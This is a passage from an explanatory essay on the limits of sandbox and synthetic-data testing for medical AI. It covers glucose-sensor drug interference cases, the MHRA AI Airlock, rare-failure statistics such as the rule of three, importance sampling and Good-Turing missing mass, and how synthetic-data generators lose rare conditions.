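# Can sandbox testing on synthetic data catch the rare failures of medical AI?

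## Sandboxes, synthetic data and the argument against relying on them

Medical AI is software that interprets clinical data or acts on it, for example by drafting consultation notes or setting the dose on an insulin pump. Developers need evidence that such a product is safe before they release it, and some of that evidence increasingly comes from sandbox validation. This means testing the product in a controlled environment where its output cannot affect patient care. The test cases are often synthetic data, which are artificial records, images, text or conversations designed to reflect the properties of real ones. Critics object that a product can pass every such test and still fail in circumstances that arise only when clinicians and patients use it.

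Automated insulin delivery provides an example of what the critics have in mind. A sensor under the skin estimates the wearer's glucose, and an algorithm uses the estimate to adjust an insulin pump. *Interference of Intravenous Acetaminophen with Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (Matsuyama, Meiri and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-year-old boy with type 1 diabetes who wore one of these systems, Medtronic's MiniMed 780G pump with a Guardian 4 sensor, while in hospital for an appendectomy. After the operation he received the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) through a vein every six hours. An hour after the first dose, the sensor showed a glucose level of 171 mg/dL, while a blood test showed 95. In automatic mode, the algorithm could have responded to the false reading by delivering insulin that the boy did not need. The staff had switched the pump to manual mode for the infusion,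 and he came to no harm.

The error comes from the sensor's chemistry. Sensors of this type oxidise glucose, which produces hydrogen peroxide, and then measure the electrons that the peroxide releases under a voltage. Acetaminophen also oxidises easily, so it adds to the signal. Doctors already knew that acetaminophen taken by mouth had this effect. A 1 g dose raised the reading of an older Medtronic sensor by 21 mg/dL. In the boy, the error was much larger, an estimated 55 to 114 mg/dL at its peak, and it tended to be largest when his true glucose was lowest, when surplus insulin is most dangerous. Matsuyama and colleagues knew of no earlier study of the effect with intravenous acetaminophen.

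A simulated patient would have revealed this only if somebody had put the drug into the simulation. The review *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (2026) lists what the standard simulator for insulin algorithms represents, which is glucose, digestion, insulin, and sensor and pump errors, but not painkillers. An algorithm could therefore pass every run in such a simulator and still respond to a false reading of 171. The case report does not document which simulations Medtronic ran on the 780G, so it is evidence of how a gap can arise but is not enough to judge the company's testing.

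### Two meanings of "sandbox"

So far, "sandbox" has meant a test environment. A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a regulator and developers test products together to learn how the rules should apply. Taking part does not give a product official clearance, though "tested in the regulator's sandbox" may sound as if it does.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has run a regulatory sandbox for medical AI, the AI Airlock, since spring 2024. Four companies completed the pilot, and seven more developers took part in the second phase. The agency launched a third phase on 6 October 2026, which concentrates on oversight after release, according to the programme's web page, *AI Airlock*. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) lists the first year's objectives, which were to investigate regulatory problems with real products, recommend changes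 to the framework, evaluate the programme and secure further funding, but not to clear products for sale.

The Airlock has three testing environments. The simulation environment is a workshop where regulators, clinicians, lawyers and technical experts talk through scenarios, and nobody needs to run the product. In the virtual environment, the developer runs the product on a computer, using real or synthetic data, and examines its output. In the real-world environment, the developer installs the product where clinicians would use it but keeps its output away from decisions about patients. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) specifies that "real-world testing" in the Airlock uses retrospective or synthetic data and is not a clinical investigation.

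One product, TORTUS, went through all three. It transcribes a consultation, and a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots) turns the transcript into a clinical note. In the workshop, experts discussed at what point such a note-taker begins to influence diagnosis. For the virtual test, the company TORTUS AI ran the product on 493 acted or scripted consultations. For the real-world test, it ran transcripts of real consultations through a parallel process that did not change the clinicians' own notes, as it explains in its chapter of MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The critics' argument applies most directly to the virtual test, where both the cases and the setting are artificial.

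### How developers make synthetic data, and why

Reich, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device*, define synthetic data as artificially generated data that reflect the properties of real data and the relationships within them. Developers produce such data in several quite different ways. The generator is the model, simulator or procedure that produces the cases, and its source data are the real records used to build or fit it.

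Mechanistic simulation begins with equations for how the body works. The best-known clinical example is the insulin simulator already mentioned, which the universities of Virginia and Padova developed. Each of its virtual patients is a set of numbers drawn from a distribution meant to match the variation among real people with type 1 diabetes. The first population had 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. In a test, the simulator computes a patient's glucose, adds sensor error and passes the reading to the insulin-dosing algorithm. It then adds pump error to the algorithm's dose and uses the result to compute the next reading. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of such algorithms.

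Other generators start from patient records. If a product predicts risk from a table with one row per patient, a developer can fit a statistical model to a real table and draw new rows from it. Reich and colleagues mainly discuss this sort of tabular data. Some methods combine records with physiology. In *Validation of a model-based virtual trials method for tight glycemic control*, Chase, Suhaimi and colleagues (2010) used virtual intensive-care patients derived from the data of 211 real patients in a trial in Liège. They used matched groups from the trial to check whether the virtual patients' predictions held up independently of the data used to create them.

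LLMs can write synthetic text. Philips, one of the companies in the Airlock pilot, was developing a tool that drafts the summary section of a radiology report, and it wanted more test reports with abnormal findings. It gave an LLM real reports from MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified hospital records, and prompted it to keep each report's format but invent different findings. This produced 4,000 synthetic reports. Two radiologists compared a small sample with the originals, and one of them remarked that the synthetic and real reports were indistinguishable.

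Philips also edited cases by hand to test whether a second LLM, which it used as a grader, could detect clinically important errors. Its team took 20 real reports and made five altered versions of each, 100 in all, with errors such as swapping left and right, exchanging one organ for another or negating a finding. The team did the same with 20 synthetic reports. The advantage of edited cases is that the tester knows exactly what is wrong with each one.

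Conversations for testing can be acted. Of the 493 consultations in the TORTUS test set, 50 came from a project in which 7 clinicians saw 57 actors playing patients. Junior doctors and senior medical students role-played another 271 in the style of a clinical examination. Five medical experts wrote transcripts for 152, and TORTUS employees read 20 of them aloud to supply audio.

Privacy is one reason to use synthetic data. The English health service tested an LLM tool for summarising patient information without using any patient data, according to the NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*. Synthetic data does not guarantee privacy, however, because a generator fitted to real records may produce output that still legally counts as personal data, a question Mitchell and Redrup Hill examine in *Are synthetic health data personal data*. Another reason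 is the scarcity of available real data. TORTUS AI noted that larger collections of real clinical dialogue exist but are not freely available for research. Simulation is also cheap and fast. The Virginia and Padova simulator can simulate 24 hours of insulin control in under two seconds, according to the review *Diabetes Technology* (2012).

Developers also value synthetic data because it lets them produce rare cases on demand. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* (2011) lists events that a simulator can stage, such as sensor dropouts, large calibration errors, communication failures and meals the patient never announced to the system. Some of these would seldom occur in a clinical study, and researchers could not ethically provoke others. Staging rare cases is among the main uses of synthetic testing, so anyone who objects that it misses rare cases has to specify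 which ones.

### The argument in four steps

The objection is easiest to assess as a series of numbered steps. In it, a "condition" means a combination of patient, equipment, workflow and user circumstances under which a product runs.

1. A synthetic test contains only conditions supplied by its source data, its simulator's rules or its designers.
2. Some harmful failures depend on conditions that none of these supplied.
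3. A sandbox holds fixed things that use changes, such as staff behaviour, local systems and time.
4. So a clean sandbox result cannot show that such failures are absent.

Step 1 matters in practice, even though it looks almost true by definition. The 2008 and 2013 versions of the Virginia and Padova simulator modelled neither the daily variation in insulin sensitivity nor the dawn phenomenon, an early-morning rise in glucose. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the same meal therefore produced identical glucose curves at breakfast and dinner. Testing on these versions would not have revealed that an algorithm handled these morning changes badly. The 2017 version added both patterns.

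Step 1 is harder to apply to LLM generators. When Philips compared diagnosis codes, the synthetic reports contained several that did not occur in the real ones. Philips had asked the generator to go beyond the records it was given. Step 1 still holds if "source data" includes the text the LLM was originally trained on, but nobody can list in advance the conditions that such a model might supply.

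A set of real records is limited too, since it contains only the patients who happened to be in it, so the argument applies in part to all testing before release. But real records can contain a condition that nobody thought of. A hospital's files may include children who received intravenous acetaminophen while wearing a glucose sensor, whether or not anyone suspected a problem, while a simulation of the same ward includes the drug only if someone added it.

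Step 2 asserts that harmful conditions of this sort exist, and the boy's case supports it. *Dynamic Interference Testing*, a laboratory study of two other glucose sensors, mentions further possible examples: alcohol or skin medication near the sensor, the drug N-acetyl-cysteine and high levels of uric acid in the body. Designers can close each of these gaps in a simulator once they know about it, but Step 2 requires only that some gaps remain when the product goes on sale. The argument leaves open how many remain and how much harm they do, which are empirical questions.

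MHRA's second-phase report finds that controlled testing does not sufficiently replicate performance in use. It also describes two changes relevant to step 3. People may check a product's output less carefully once they have found it reliable, and if the product depends on another company's LLM, that model's behaviour may change. A designer could imitate either change in a test, for example by simulating a user who approves every note unread, but would first have to anticipate the change.

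Steps 1 and 2 alone establish the conclusion for the day of release, and step 3 extends it to the months and years afterwards. The conclusion concerns only what a *clean* result can show about one class of failure. Synthetic testing still has value, because a failed test is informative even when a passed one proves little. If an algorithm drives a virtual child's glucose dangerously low after an ordinary breakfast, its developer has a strong reason not to try it on a real child. *Diabetes Technology* notes that good simulated performance does not guarantee performance in patients, but that simulation helps to test extreme situations and rule out poor designs. Reich and colleagues likewise want synthetic data to supplement other evidence, not replace it.

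### Rare, untested and newly arising failures

People who worry about "rare failures" in medical AI may have any of three problems in mind, and the remedies differ.

Some failures arise only after release. The NHS article on its summarisation tool raises the question of whether a developer might later replace the underlying LLM with a newer version, such as Claude 4.6 in place of Claude 3.7. If the new model introduces a new fault, no test of the original product could have found it, regardless of the test's size or data source. The developer can test the replacement before switching, but staff may also gradually change how carefully they read the output, and that change has no obvious point at which to test for it. Detecting it requires post-market monitoring, the systematic collection and analysis of evidence about a product's safety and performance after release. Regulators generally call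 this post-market surveillance, and UK law requires manufacturers to do it.

An untested failure is present on the day of release, but no test included the condition that triggers it. Hydroxyurea, a drug for some cancers and sickle cell disease, triggered such a failure in Dexcom glucose sensors. A 69-year-old woman with diabetes who took the drug noticed that her sensor was reading high. Medical Dialogues' *Hydroxyurea interferes with CGM reading in type 1 diabetes patient* reports that it once showed 254 mg/dL while a different make of sensor showed 128. The discovery came from communication between one patient and one physician, and Dexcom notified clinicians and patients in February 2020. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Avoid Hydroxyurea Use with Control-IQ Technology* now tells people on the drug not to use the company's automated insulin system, which relies on sensor readings, because false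 high readings could lead it to deliver too much insulin.

More test cases from the same generator would not have helped with the hydroxyurea or intravenous acetaminophen errors, because neither is a matter of chance once its condition is present. Matsuyama and colleagues analysed six of the boy's infusions and found a false rise after every one. A simulator could not have discovered the interference either, since its developers would have had to know of the effect to write it into the equations. Once somebody has found the effect at the bedside or in a laboratory, a simulator can calculate how much surplus insulin an algorithm would give in response.

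A rare failure in the strict sense is a harmful error so rare per use that it will probably not occur in a test of ordinary size, even if the test includes all the right conditions. LLMs are prone to such failures because they can respond differently to the same input. In the Airlock pilot, the company AutoMedica put 436 medical questions to its guideline assistant and found no hallucinations (fabricated statements), compared with 23 from a baseline model. MHRA still recommended that guidance stress monitoring after release, because hallucinations may be rare in pre-release tests. Some failures are both rare per use and untested, such as the errors caused by hydroxyurea, which few people with diabetes take. But when the test includes the condition and the product only occasionally gets it wrong, running more cases of the same kind helps. The number required depends on how low an error rate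 the developer needs to rule out.

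## How many cases it takes to find a rare failure

Suppose a product makes a harmful error in a fraction p of its uses, and its developer runs n independent test cases that are typical of real use. Each case passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n pass, a high p is implausible, because a product with a high failure rate would probably have failed at least once, but p could still be above zero.

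By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would have produced a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The equation therefore reduces to np ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

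This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who read or published reports of operations without complications, provided the report covered more than 30 patients. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson give the example of a hospital that moves low-risk patients with a suspected heart attack to beds without heart monitoring. If none of the first 100 comes to harm, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

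The bound is a worst case. For a single best estimate after zero events, Quigley and colleagues propose 2/(5n), which is 0.4% in the hospital example. This estimate is useful for guessing which of two options is safer, but a developer who must show that a failure rate is below some limit needs the upper bound.

### What 436 clean answers rule out

The rule helps interpret a result from AutoMedica's guideline assistant, SmartGuideline, which gave 436 answers without a hallucination. When a clinician asks a question, SmartGuideline looks up passages in a curated collection of UK clinical guidelines and drug information, and an LLM composes an answer from them, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. In the main test, UK doctors put questions to either SmartGuideline or a baseline model, ChatGPT-4o, without knowing which one they were using, and evaluators checked every answer by hand.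 The baseline produced 23 hallucinations in its own 436 answers, a rate of 5.3%.

The test is strong evidence that SmartGuideline hallucinates less often than the baseline. If it had hallucinated at the baseline's rate, the chance of 436 answers without a hallucination would have been less than one in a billion. AutoMedica had planned the test to compare the two. According to MHRA's pilot report, the company expected hallucinations in about 5% of the baseline's answers and in none of its own product's, and calculated that 203 answers from each would be enough to detect the difference.

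The test is much less informative about how often SmartGuideline hallucinates. The upper bound is 3/436, or about one answer in 145. A product that hallucinated once in every 1,000 answers would have passed the same test 65% of the time, and one that did so once in every 10,000 would have passed 96% of the time.

The difference between "none observed" and "at most 0.7%" affected the product's risk score, which the pilot report calculates by multiplying a score for likelihood by a score for severity. Because SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations in the test, the report gave them the lowest score, 1, for both. It gave the baseline's hallucinations a 3 for severity, and not finding a hallucination in a test does not make it less severe. The report gave a likelihood of 2 to another error, failing to answer, which the baseline made at a rate of 0.7%. With the same likelihood score for SmartGuideline's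 upper bound and a severity of 3, hallucinations would have a worst-case score of 6 instead of 1.

AutoMedica's other test results do not justify a tighter bound. An earlier version of SmartGuideline gave 413 answers, also without hallucinations, and pooling the two tests would halve the bound to about 0.35%, but the company changed the product in between. The earlier version failed to answer 8.5% of questions, compared with 1.1% for the later one, so it had fewer chances to produce hallucinations. AutoMedica also collected 10,000 answers in a consistency test by asking 1,000 questions ten times each. The ten answers to each question are not independent cases, and the company measured how similar they were, not how many contained hallucinations.

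The rule of three also assumes that the test cases are typical of use. AutoMedica derived its questions from the guidelines and the drug reference, not from a sample of what clinicians ask. The product performed well when asked for the "signs that indicate need for referral" in venous leg ulcer disease, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria". The 0.7% bound therefore applies to questions like those in the test, and clinicians may word theirs differently.

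### The cost of reaching 1 in 10,000

To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer needs 3/0.0001 = 30,000 cases without a failure, nearly 70 times as many as AutoMedica checked for each system. If one case fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs about 47,000 cases. If the developer then repairs the product, they have to start the count again with new cases, because the repaired product has been fitted to the old ones.

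Whether 1 in 10,000 is strict enough depends on how much harm a failure does and how often the system is used. At that rate, a service that answers 10,000 questions a day would fail about once a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that LLM test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A test can therefore miss failures that will occur in use, even when its queries closely match real ones.

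Someone also has to check the answers. If the checkers catch only a fraction s of the failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(sn), so missing half the failures doubles it. Using an LLM as the checker makes it practical to check 30,000 answers but adds errors of its own. Philips used an LLM to score the accuracy of radiology report summaries, and two radiologists reviewed its scores for 70 summaries. They agreed with 105 of the 140 scores they judged between them, according to MHRA.

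Statistical methods can correct for an imperfect checker if people recheck some of its verdicts. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, tested such a method on recorded sessions of AI coding agents. They wanted to show, with 95% confidence, that the next session had less than a 10% chance of containing a kind of failure not seen before. With a perfect checker, this took 3,045 sessions on average, each with a reliable verdict. With an imperfect automatic checker and partial rechecking, it took only 896 reliable verdicts but 8,943 sessions. The method saves expert time by using more test cases, which suits a developer who can generate cases cheaply.

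### Oversampling the dangerous cases

A generator can supply 30,000 cases where a hospital might take years to collect them. It can also make each case more informative. The overall failure rate is a sum over all the conditions c under which people use the product:

P(failure) = Σ P(c) × P(failure given c)

Here P(c) is the share of real use that falls under condition c. If most failures come from a few rare conditions, a test that follows the proportions of real use wastes nearly all its cases on situations the product handles well. The developer can instead generate many cases of the dangerous conditions, measure the product's failure rate in each, and multiply that rate by P(c). Statisticians call this importance sampling.

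Suppose that on 1 day in 1,000, users of an insulin system take a drug that disturbs its glucose sensor. The system gives a harmful dose on a tenth of those days and is safe on all other days. The true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000 days. The developer simulates 2,000 days, half of them with the drug, then weights each day by the share of real days with its condition (drug or no drug), divided by that condition's share of simulated days.

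| Condition | Share of real use | Share of test | Days tested | Failures | Weight | Failures × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the drug | 0.1% | 50% | 1,000 | 100 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Not on the drug | 99.9% | 50% | 1,000 | 0 | 1.998 | 0 |

The weighted failures add up to 0.2, and dividing that by 2,000 days gives the correct rate, 0.0001. If the simulation had used 2,000 days in natural proportions, it would have contained about two days on the drug and had an 82% chance of producing no failures.

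*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) gives the relative error of plain sampling as √((1 − p)/(np)), where p is the probability of failure and n is the number of samples. By that formula, a developer would need about a million ordinary days to match the roughly 10% relative error of these 2,000.

Engineers already use the technique on other safety-critical systems, including autonomous driving and aircraft collision avoidance, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes. Testers do not always have to know in advance which conditions are dangerous. In one experiment, Kruse and colleagues simulated an F-16 fighter diving while its sensors drifted, and an algorithm repeatedly shifted the sampling towards drift patterns that brought the aircraft closer to a crash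 or a stall. For LLMs, Liu, Didier and colleagues devote more of their sampling to partly written outputs that look likely to end in the failure of interest (*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, 2026). These methods can find combinations that no designer suspected, as long as the simulator or model can produce them.

The calculation depends on numbers that the test cannot provide, such as how often users take the drug. If they take it on 3 days in 1,000 rather than the assumed 1 in 1,000, the true failure rate is 3 in 10,000, but the test results are the same and the developer still reports 1 in 10,000. Li and colleagues' method allows testers to oversample, but only if they know the ratio between each task's frequency in real use and in the test, and that ratio is bounded. A developer who asks an LLM for "unusual" patients has no such ratio. The failures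 found this way are worth fixing, but the developer cannot calculate a failure rate from them.

Oversampling also leaves fewer cases from ordinary conditions. In the example, the 1,000 days without the drug produced no failures, but by the rule of three the failure rate on such days could still be as high as 0.3%, which is 30 times the target. The 2,000 simulated days are as informative as a million days without oversampling only if the developer already has good reason to think that ordinary days are safe. Otherwise, the developer also needs about 30,000 ordinary days. A simulator that runs a day in seconds can produce that many, so synthetic testing does solve the problem of getting enough cases.

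### Sampling error and generator error

A synthetic test estimates how often the product fails on the generator's cases, but the developer wants to know how often it will fail on real ones. The estimate can be wrong in two ways. Sampling error is the difference between the failure rate on the n cases tested and the rate across all the cases the generator could produce. Generator error is the difference between the rate across all those possible cases and the rate in real use.

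Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a hundred times as many cases make it ten times smaller, but generator error stays the same. For example, a note-taking product might record the wrong dose whenever patient and doctor talk at once, while the generator's speakers always take turns. After a million synthetic consultations without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate. That bound applies only to consultations in which people take turns. If one real consultation in 1,000 includes a dose spoken over another voice, the real failure rate is over 300 times the bound.

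The sum over conditions helps separate three ways a generator can be wrong. It may produce a condition too often or too rarely, which reweighting corrects if the developer knows the true share. It may include a condition but make it too easy or too hard, so that P(failure given c) is wrong. The early Virginia and Padova simulator had this fault because it simulated breakfast without the early-morning rise in glucose. Reweighting breakfasts or simulating more of them would not have helped, because the developers needed data on real mornings. The generator may also never produce a condition. Reweighting cannot correct this, because calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. Kruse and colleagues state that importance sampling is valid only if the sampling distribution covers every region where failures occur.

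Generating more cases than the source data contains can still be worthwhile. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) consider a test set with so few patients from a minority group that the measured performance for that group is very noisy. A generator fitted to the whole test set can learn relationships that hold across all patients and use them to generate more cases for the small group. They acknowledge that this adds no new information, but the generator's error may be smaller than the noise it replaces. Researchers can test whether it is where they have enough real data to measure the real-synthetic gap.

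Van Breugel and colleagues estimate the generator's error by training several generators independently, testing the product on the output of each, and treating the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty. The spread shows how much the result depends on chance differences in how the generators are fitted. But all the generators are trained on the same records, so if those records include nobody with a certain condition, the results for that condition may be similar and all wrong.

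### Estimating what the records never contained

Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked at Bletchley Park in the 1940s on how to estimate how much is missing from a set of records without seeing the missing part, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. This quantity is now called the missing mass. Here, it is the probability that the next real case falls under a condition absent from the source data.

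The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of conditions that occur exactly once in the data, divided by the number of records n. If each record is compared with all the others, the estimate is the share of records whose condition is not found in the others. If future cases come from the same population, about the same share of them should have conditions not found in the records.

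Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer builds a generator from 50,000 patient records, and 600 conditions appear in only one record each. The estimated missing mass is 600/50,000, so about 1.2% of future cases would involve conditions that the records do not contain. If the developer wants to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, this uncovered share is 120 times that rate. Generating a million cases would not reduce the share if the generator only reproduces conditions in its records.

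*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's mean squared error is about 0.6/n in the worst case. For n = 50,000 records, this corresponds to a typical error of up to 0.35 percentage points. An estimate of 1.2% is accurate enough to show that the missing mass is far above 0.01%. But the possible error is 35 times that target, so a much lower estimate from the same number of records could not, on this guarantee alone, show that the missing mass is below 0.01%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator is reliable in relative terms for every possible distribution, so testers cannot avoid making some assumption about how common the rare conditions are.

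The number of cases needed also depends heavily on what counts as one condition. *Characterizing treatment pathways at scale using the OHDSI network* (Hripcsak, Ryan and colleagues, 2016) followed the medication of newly treated patients for three years, using 11 databases from four countries. Of 1,182,792 patients with high blood pressure, 24% had taken a sequence of drugs that nobody else in the data had taken. The figure was 10% for type 2 diabetes and 11% for depression. If a condition means a complete sequence of drugs, the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass for high blood pressure is therefore 24%, even with more than a million patients. If it means only the first drug prescribed, the missing mass would be close to zero.

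Neither definition is right for every product. The broad one lets a developer report almost complete coverage while grouping together patients for whom the product behaves very differently. Under the narrow one, nearly a quarter of patients count as uncovered, although many of their drug sequences probably don't affect how the product behaves. A useful definition is narrow enough that the product is about equally likely to fail on any case within a condition. To find one, a developer needs some knowledge of what makes the product fail and records that contain the relevant details. For example, if a database doesn't record who wears a glucose sensor, the developer can't tell whether it lacks sensor wearers on a particular drug.

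Coverage is also low when a condition has too few examples, because a generator trained on only one or two has little basis for simulating it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the Good-Turing approach to the share of use that falls under conditions with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. This share is at least as large as the missing mass, which includes only conditions with no examples.

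All of these estimates assume that the records are a random sample of future use. In the data of Hripcsak and colleagues, the diabetes drug gliclazide appeared only in the British database, where it was the most common second-line treatment. A developer with only American records could calculate a low missing mass, which would be correct for American patients but would not show that the records lacked a common British treatment.

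A similar mistake is to count the conditions in the synthetic test set instead of those in the source data. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the statistics of species discovery to fuzzers, programs that look for software faults by running huge numbers of generated inputs. Just as an ecologist estimates the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species, a tester can estimate the chance that the next input reveals new behaviour. The estimate covers only what that fuzzer can find. If a developer generates a million synthetic patients and every condition that appears does so at least twice, the Good-Turing estimate is zero. This means that the generator has run out of new conditions, but the missing mass in real use could still be any size.

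### What the replies repair

Synthetic data can include cases that are missing from the generator's source records. A mechanistic simulator can combine a high dose, a missed meal and a failing sensor even if no patient has ever had all three. An expert can add a drug interaction known from the laboratory. Even a generator fitted to records may combine familiar features in new ways. These methods reduce the share of conditions that the synthetic data leaves out, and they are the best available way to cover conditions that someone can name.

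An added condition must also behave realistically. Before the case of the boy in hospital, a developer could have simulated acetaminophen using the known effect of an oral dose on an older sensor. But the intravenous drug distorted the boy's readings far more, so that simulation would have understated the danger even though it included the drug.

A developer also can't tell from a list of added conditions how many are still missing, because the Good-Turing estimate requires a random sample of real cases and an expert's list is not one. The developer can estimate the share of real cases still uncovered by taking a fresh sample of real records and counting how many fall outside the enlarged set of conditions. If none of 3,000 do, the uncovered share is at most 0.1%. Lowering that bound to 0.01% takes 30,000 fresh records, although nobody has to judge the product's output on them.

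The product may handle most of the uncovered 1.2% of cases correctly, so this missing mass is not a failure rate. If the product fails in these cases no more often than the target of 1 in 10,000, they add only about one failure per million uses. They would exceed the target on their own only if the product failed in more than 1 in 120 of them.

The objection still needs evidence, because there is reason to expect more failures in rare conditions. Van Breugel and colleagues note that machine-learning models tend to perform less consistently on small subgroups. Some evidence may already be in the source data. Böhme's working hypothesis was that the rare species a tester has found are informative about those still undiscovered. The reasoning behind the Good-Turing estimate supports this, because each of the 600 conditions seen once would have been new to the other 49,999 records. The developer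 can run the product on those 600 real records, provided it did not learn from them. If it handles all 600 correctly, the rule of three puts its failure rate in such conditions below 0.5%. Multiplied by the 1.2% share, that limit is 0.6 failures per 10,000 uses, which is within the target. The test requires the original records, because synthetic copies would reintroduce the generator's error.

Li and colleagues apply the same idea by counting unseen kinds of failure instead of unseen conditions, so a new situation that the system handles well does not count against it. Their method requires real sessions, or sessions with a known relation to real ones, and their 3,045 sessions were enough only for a limit of 10%. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 cases, even if the test found no failures.

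A real test set also has missing mass. If a hospital can provide 2,000 patients for a test, and the generator was built from 50,000, the synthetic test may well include conditions that the real one lacks. The missing mass is therefore no reason to prefer a small real test set to a synthetic one built from far more patients. But this comparison doesn't change the 1.2%, and knowing that another test would have missed more doesn't much help a regulator decide whether a product is safe enough.

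Each additional real patient may bring a condition that nobody had recorded. If future patients come from the same population, the share of them with unrecorded conditions can only fall as records accumulate. Additional synthetic patients reduce that share only when the generator produces conditions that are missing from its records but occur in real patients. After release, every use of the product adds a real case, although a rare failure may take a long time to appear.

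## What generated patient data leaves out

A generator built from 50,000 patient records leaves out anything missing from those records, unless its designers or an LLM's wider training supply it. It may also lose conditions that the records contain. Rare ones are the most likely to disappear, because several stages in making synthetic data favour common cases.

### How rare cases drop out

If only one patient in the records has a condition, a generator cannot separate the features of the condition from those of the patient. *Synthetic data, synthetic trust* (Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard, 2025), a Viewpoint article about tabular health records, gives the example of generating 1,000 records from ten Native American patients. If a product handled all 1,000 correctly, the rule of three would put its failure rate in this group below 0.3%. But the records reflect the variation among only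 ten people, and a test on ten real patients with no failures would only put the rate below 26%.

Training then gives rare records little weight. Many generators learn by making the real records as probable as possible on average, which means maximising

(1/n) Σ log q(xᵢ)

where q(xᵢ) is the probability that the generator assigns to record i. With 50,000 records, a condition that occurs once contributes 1/50,000 of the total. An improvement a hundredth as large across half the records counts for 250 times as much, so a generator with limited capacity spends it on common patterns. The logarithm gives rare records some protection, because it falls without limit as q approaches zero.

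Generative adversarial networks (GANs) offer less protection against leaving out rare conditions. In a GAN, one network produces images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones, and the first adjusts until the second no longer can. The first network can nearly achieve this with convincing images of common conditions alone, so training penalises it only weakly for omitting a rare one. GANs were the main type of generator in 119 of the 160 studies reviewed in *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, 2026).

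Even a condition that the generator has learned can be missing from its output. An LLM calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the developer chooses how to draw from these probabilities. A temperature T replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a temperature below 1 favours likely words. Top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps the most likely words until their combined probability reaches 95% and discards the rest. Suppose that at some point in a chest X-ray report, the model gives "no" a probability of 99% and "large" 1%. A temperature of 0.7 reduces the 1% to 0.14%. Top-p sampling removes "large" because "no" already exceeds 95%. A rare finding can still appear if earlier wording in the report makes it likely.

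Image generators have similar settings. A GAN turns random numbers into an image. Developers often draw those numbers only from near the middle of their range, which makes the images cleaner but less varied. Koul and colleagues list this "truncation trick" among the techniques that amplify bias.

Privacy protection also makes rare cases harder to reproduce, since an unusual combination of features can identify a patient. Differential privacy formally guarantees that including one person's record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stricter protection. If only one patient in the records had a condition, a generator with ε = 1 could be at most about 2.7 times as likely to produce that condition as a generator built without that patient. Koul and colleagues write that synthetic data put privacy at risk when they closely resemble real data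 and lose clinical validity when they differ too much. They warn that a small, poorly curated source can cause both problems at once, exposing patients with unusual combinations of features while distorting how their disease appears in the data.

### What simulators can add

A mechanistic simulator does not learn from how often things occur, so none of this applies to it directly. It can produce unseen combinations, but only from mechanisms that somebody modelled.

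In *Beyond Fidelity*, Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026) at the FDA compared 1,000 simulated CT head scans with 1,800 real ones. The simulation's designers started from a single detailed digital model of a human head, varied the ring of arteries at the base of the brain to reflect the variants found in the population, and then simulated the physics of a CT scanner to produce scans with contrast dye. The real scans came from five manufacturers' machines, and their slices ranged from under 0.5 mm to over 10 mm thick. The simulated scans clustered tightly and covered only a narrow part of the variation in brightness among the real ones.

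This comparison measured brightness, not anatomy, so it does not show that the simulated arteries were wrong or too uniform. But varying the arteries did not reproduce the variation that comes from different scanners, settings and patients, so a product that uses brightness could behave differently on the wider range of real scans.

### Four generations of synthetic records

Losses can accumulate when each generator is trained on the previous one's output. He, Xiang and colleagues (January 2026) measured this in medical text and images in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on 216,307 chest X-ray reports written by radiologists and had it write an equal number of synthetic ones. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 on the synthetic reports alone, had it write the next set, and continued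 for four generations. Because they started from a fresh copy each time, any decline came from the data and not from accumulated training.

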